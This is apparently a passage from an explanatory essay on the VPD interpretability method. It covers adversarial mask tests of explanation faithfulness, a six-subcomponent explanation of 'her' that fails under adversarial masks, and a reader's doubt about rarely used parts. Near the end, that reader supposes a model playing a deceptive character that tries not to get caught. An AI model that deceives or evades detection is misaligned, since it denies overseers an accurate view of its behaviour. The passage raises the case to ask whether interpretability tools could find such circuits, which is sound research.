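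They add that even unused circuits are slightly involved in the output, so an explanation that omits them is only mostly faithful. They accept this because omitting the circuits makes the explanation much shorter and only slightly reduces its predictive accuracy.

This answer seems good for edits that a person picks by subject. It's weaker if another optimisation process picks the masks, for instance to find the edit that best changes some behaviour, because that process can pick the same rare combinations as the adversary.

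Combining the explanations of different texts is a use that matters more to the project than editing. The combinations this requires are neither random nor worst cases, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it's unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for them. The practical standard therefore needs its own tests on the combinations people intend to use, and the table of adversarial steps can't substitute for those tests.

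### Importance without a trained function

We can also find importance values for one prompt by optimising them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues did this to study single predictions, such as "her" in "The princess lost her crown." The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost".

They froze the subcomponents and gave each one an adjustable importance value at each token position. They then minimised

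−log p(her) + λ × importance penalty

where p(her) is the masked model's probability for the word and λ sets how strongly the search favours short explanations. No function has to recognise the prompt, because the values belong to this prompt alone. The trained importance function still has a role, however. It supplies the starting values, and any subcomponent that it rates at exactly 0 stays there. If it has wrongly dismissed a subcomponent, this procedure can't bring it back.

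The adversary also needs a new restriction, because with only one prompt, r can't be shared across many texts and the adversary could adapt to that prompt's noise. The team lets it control only the subcomponents to which the trained function gave a value above 0, and masks the rest at random.

They ran the search once with random and adversarial masks, and once with every mask simply set to its importance value. The probabilities below are for "her":

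| Masks during the search | Subcomponents kept | Masks set to importance | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Set to importance | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The explanation with six subcomponents looks excellent by the usual tests, but other permitted masks reduce the probability of "her" to almost nothing. The explanation is short and easy to read. Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. The explanation also works on "The lady lost her crown".

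The six subcomponents are real. They are nearly the same as those with the strongest influence in the larger explanation. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the shorter explanation leaves out the mechanisms that suppress other predictions. Deleting everything else also removes those competing predictions, which hides the omission. A third search, which used only random masks, kept 14 subcomponents and failed the adversarial test just as badly.

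On a second prompt, testing only with masks set to the importance values could mislead someone into thinking that a handful of attention output subcomponents in the second layer do nothing. After the text `< u , v`, the original model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547, which fell to 0.015 when the team removed these subcomponents. In the explanation the team had found for this prompt, removing them with these masks left the probability at about 1.000. Under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result.

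The test can produce a false account even when the subcomponents are fixed and the only choice left is which to keep. This doesn't require a powerful importance function that recognises texts. A layerwise importance function would be vulnerable to the same problem.

Bushnaq and colleagues also treat suspiciously good performance as a sign of an unfaithful explanation, since explanations found without an adversary often beat the original model. I find this less convincing because the search rewards a higher probability for "her", not a probability of 0.586, and the explanation with 150 subcomponents also overshoots when its masks aren't adversarial. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative loss that compares the whole output distribution, which would be fairer for this question.

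They suspect that the same fault affects much of the research on finding circuits, because most methods test a circuit by removing everything else in one fixed way. Their examples make that plausible, but come from a few prompts in one small model. The gap between an ordinary ablation and the worst one could be smaller for circuits made of whole attention heads, because these have far fewer parts to combine.

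### Does the method depend on rarely used parts?

In an online discussion of VPD, one reader raised a different doubt, which was that the method seems to rely on each part affecting only a small share of tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be active much more often. The reader's examples were a model playing a deceptive character that tries not to get caught, and a model planning ahead to steer a story towards a happy ending. Such circuits might matter on one token in 10,000 during initial training, and far more often once further training makes the behaviour routine.

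The penalties favour rarely used subcomponents, but training can still keep common ones. Suppose a subcomponent has an importance of 1 wherever the network uses it. With VPD's published settings and a batch of 32,768 tokens, each use adds about 0.0004 to the training loss if the subcomponent matters on one token in 10,000, and 0.0017 if it matters on every token. Training should therefore keep a subcomponent that is always in use if removing it would raise the reconstruction loss by more than about 0.0017 nats per token. Anything central to the model should easily exceed that threshold, and VPD kept some subcomponents that are important almost everywhere, such as those that direct attention to recent tokens.

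A harder problem arises if the network uses most of its subcomponents on every text. The list of important subcomponents would then be long and nearly the same each time, so it would explain little. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not equally. Otherwise, they say, it couldn't be split into separate working parts at all.

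The count of 205 important subcomponents per token suggests that the assumption holds for the four-layer model. But it comes from the same importance values that fail under 160 adversarial steps, and a more robust decomposition might need more subcomponents per token. The reader who raised the doubt also thought that small transformers could well have short explanations, because much of what they learn to predict may have a short explanation too. The four-layer model was trained only to predict text, so we can't tell from it whether models still have short explanations after the further training that worried the reader.
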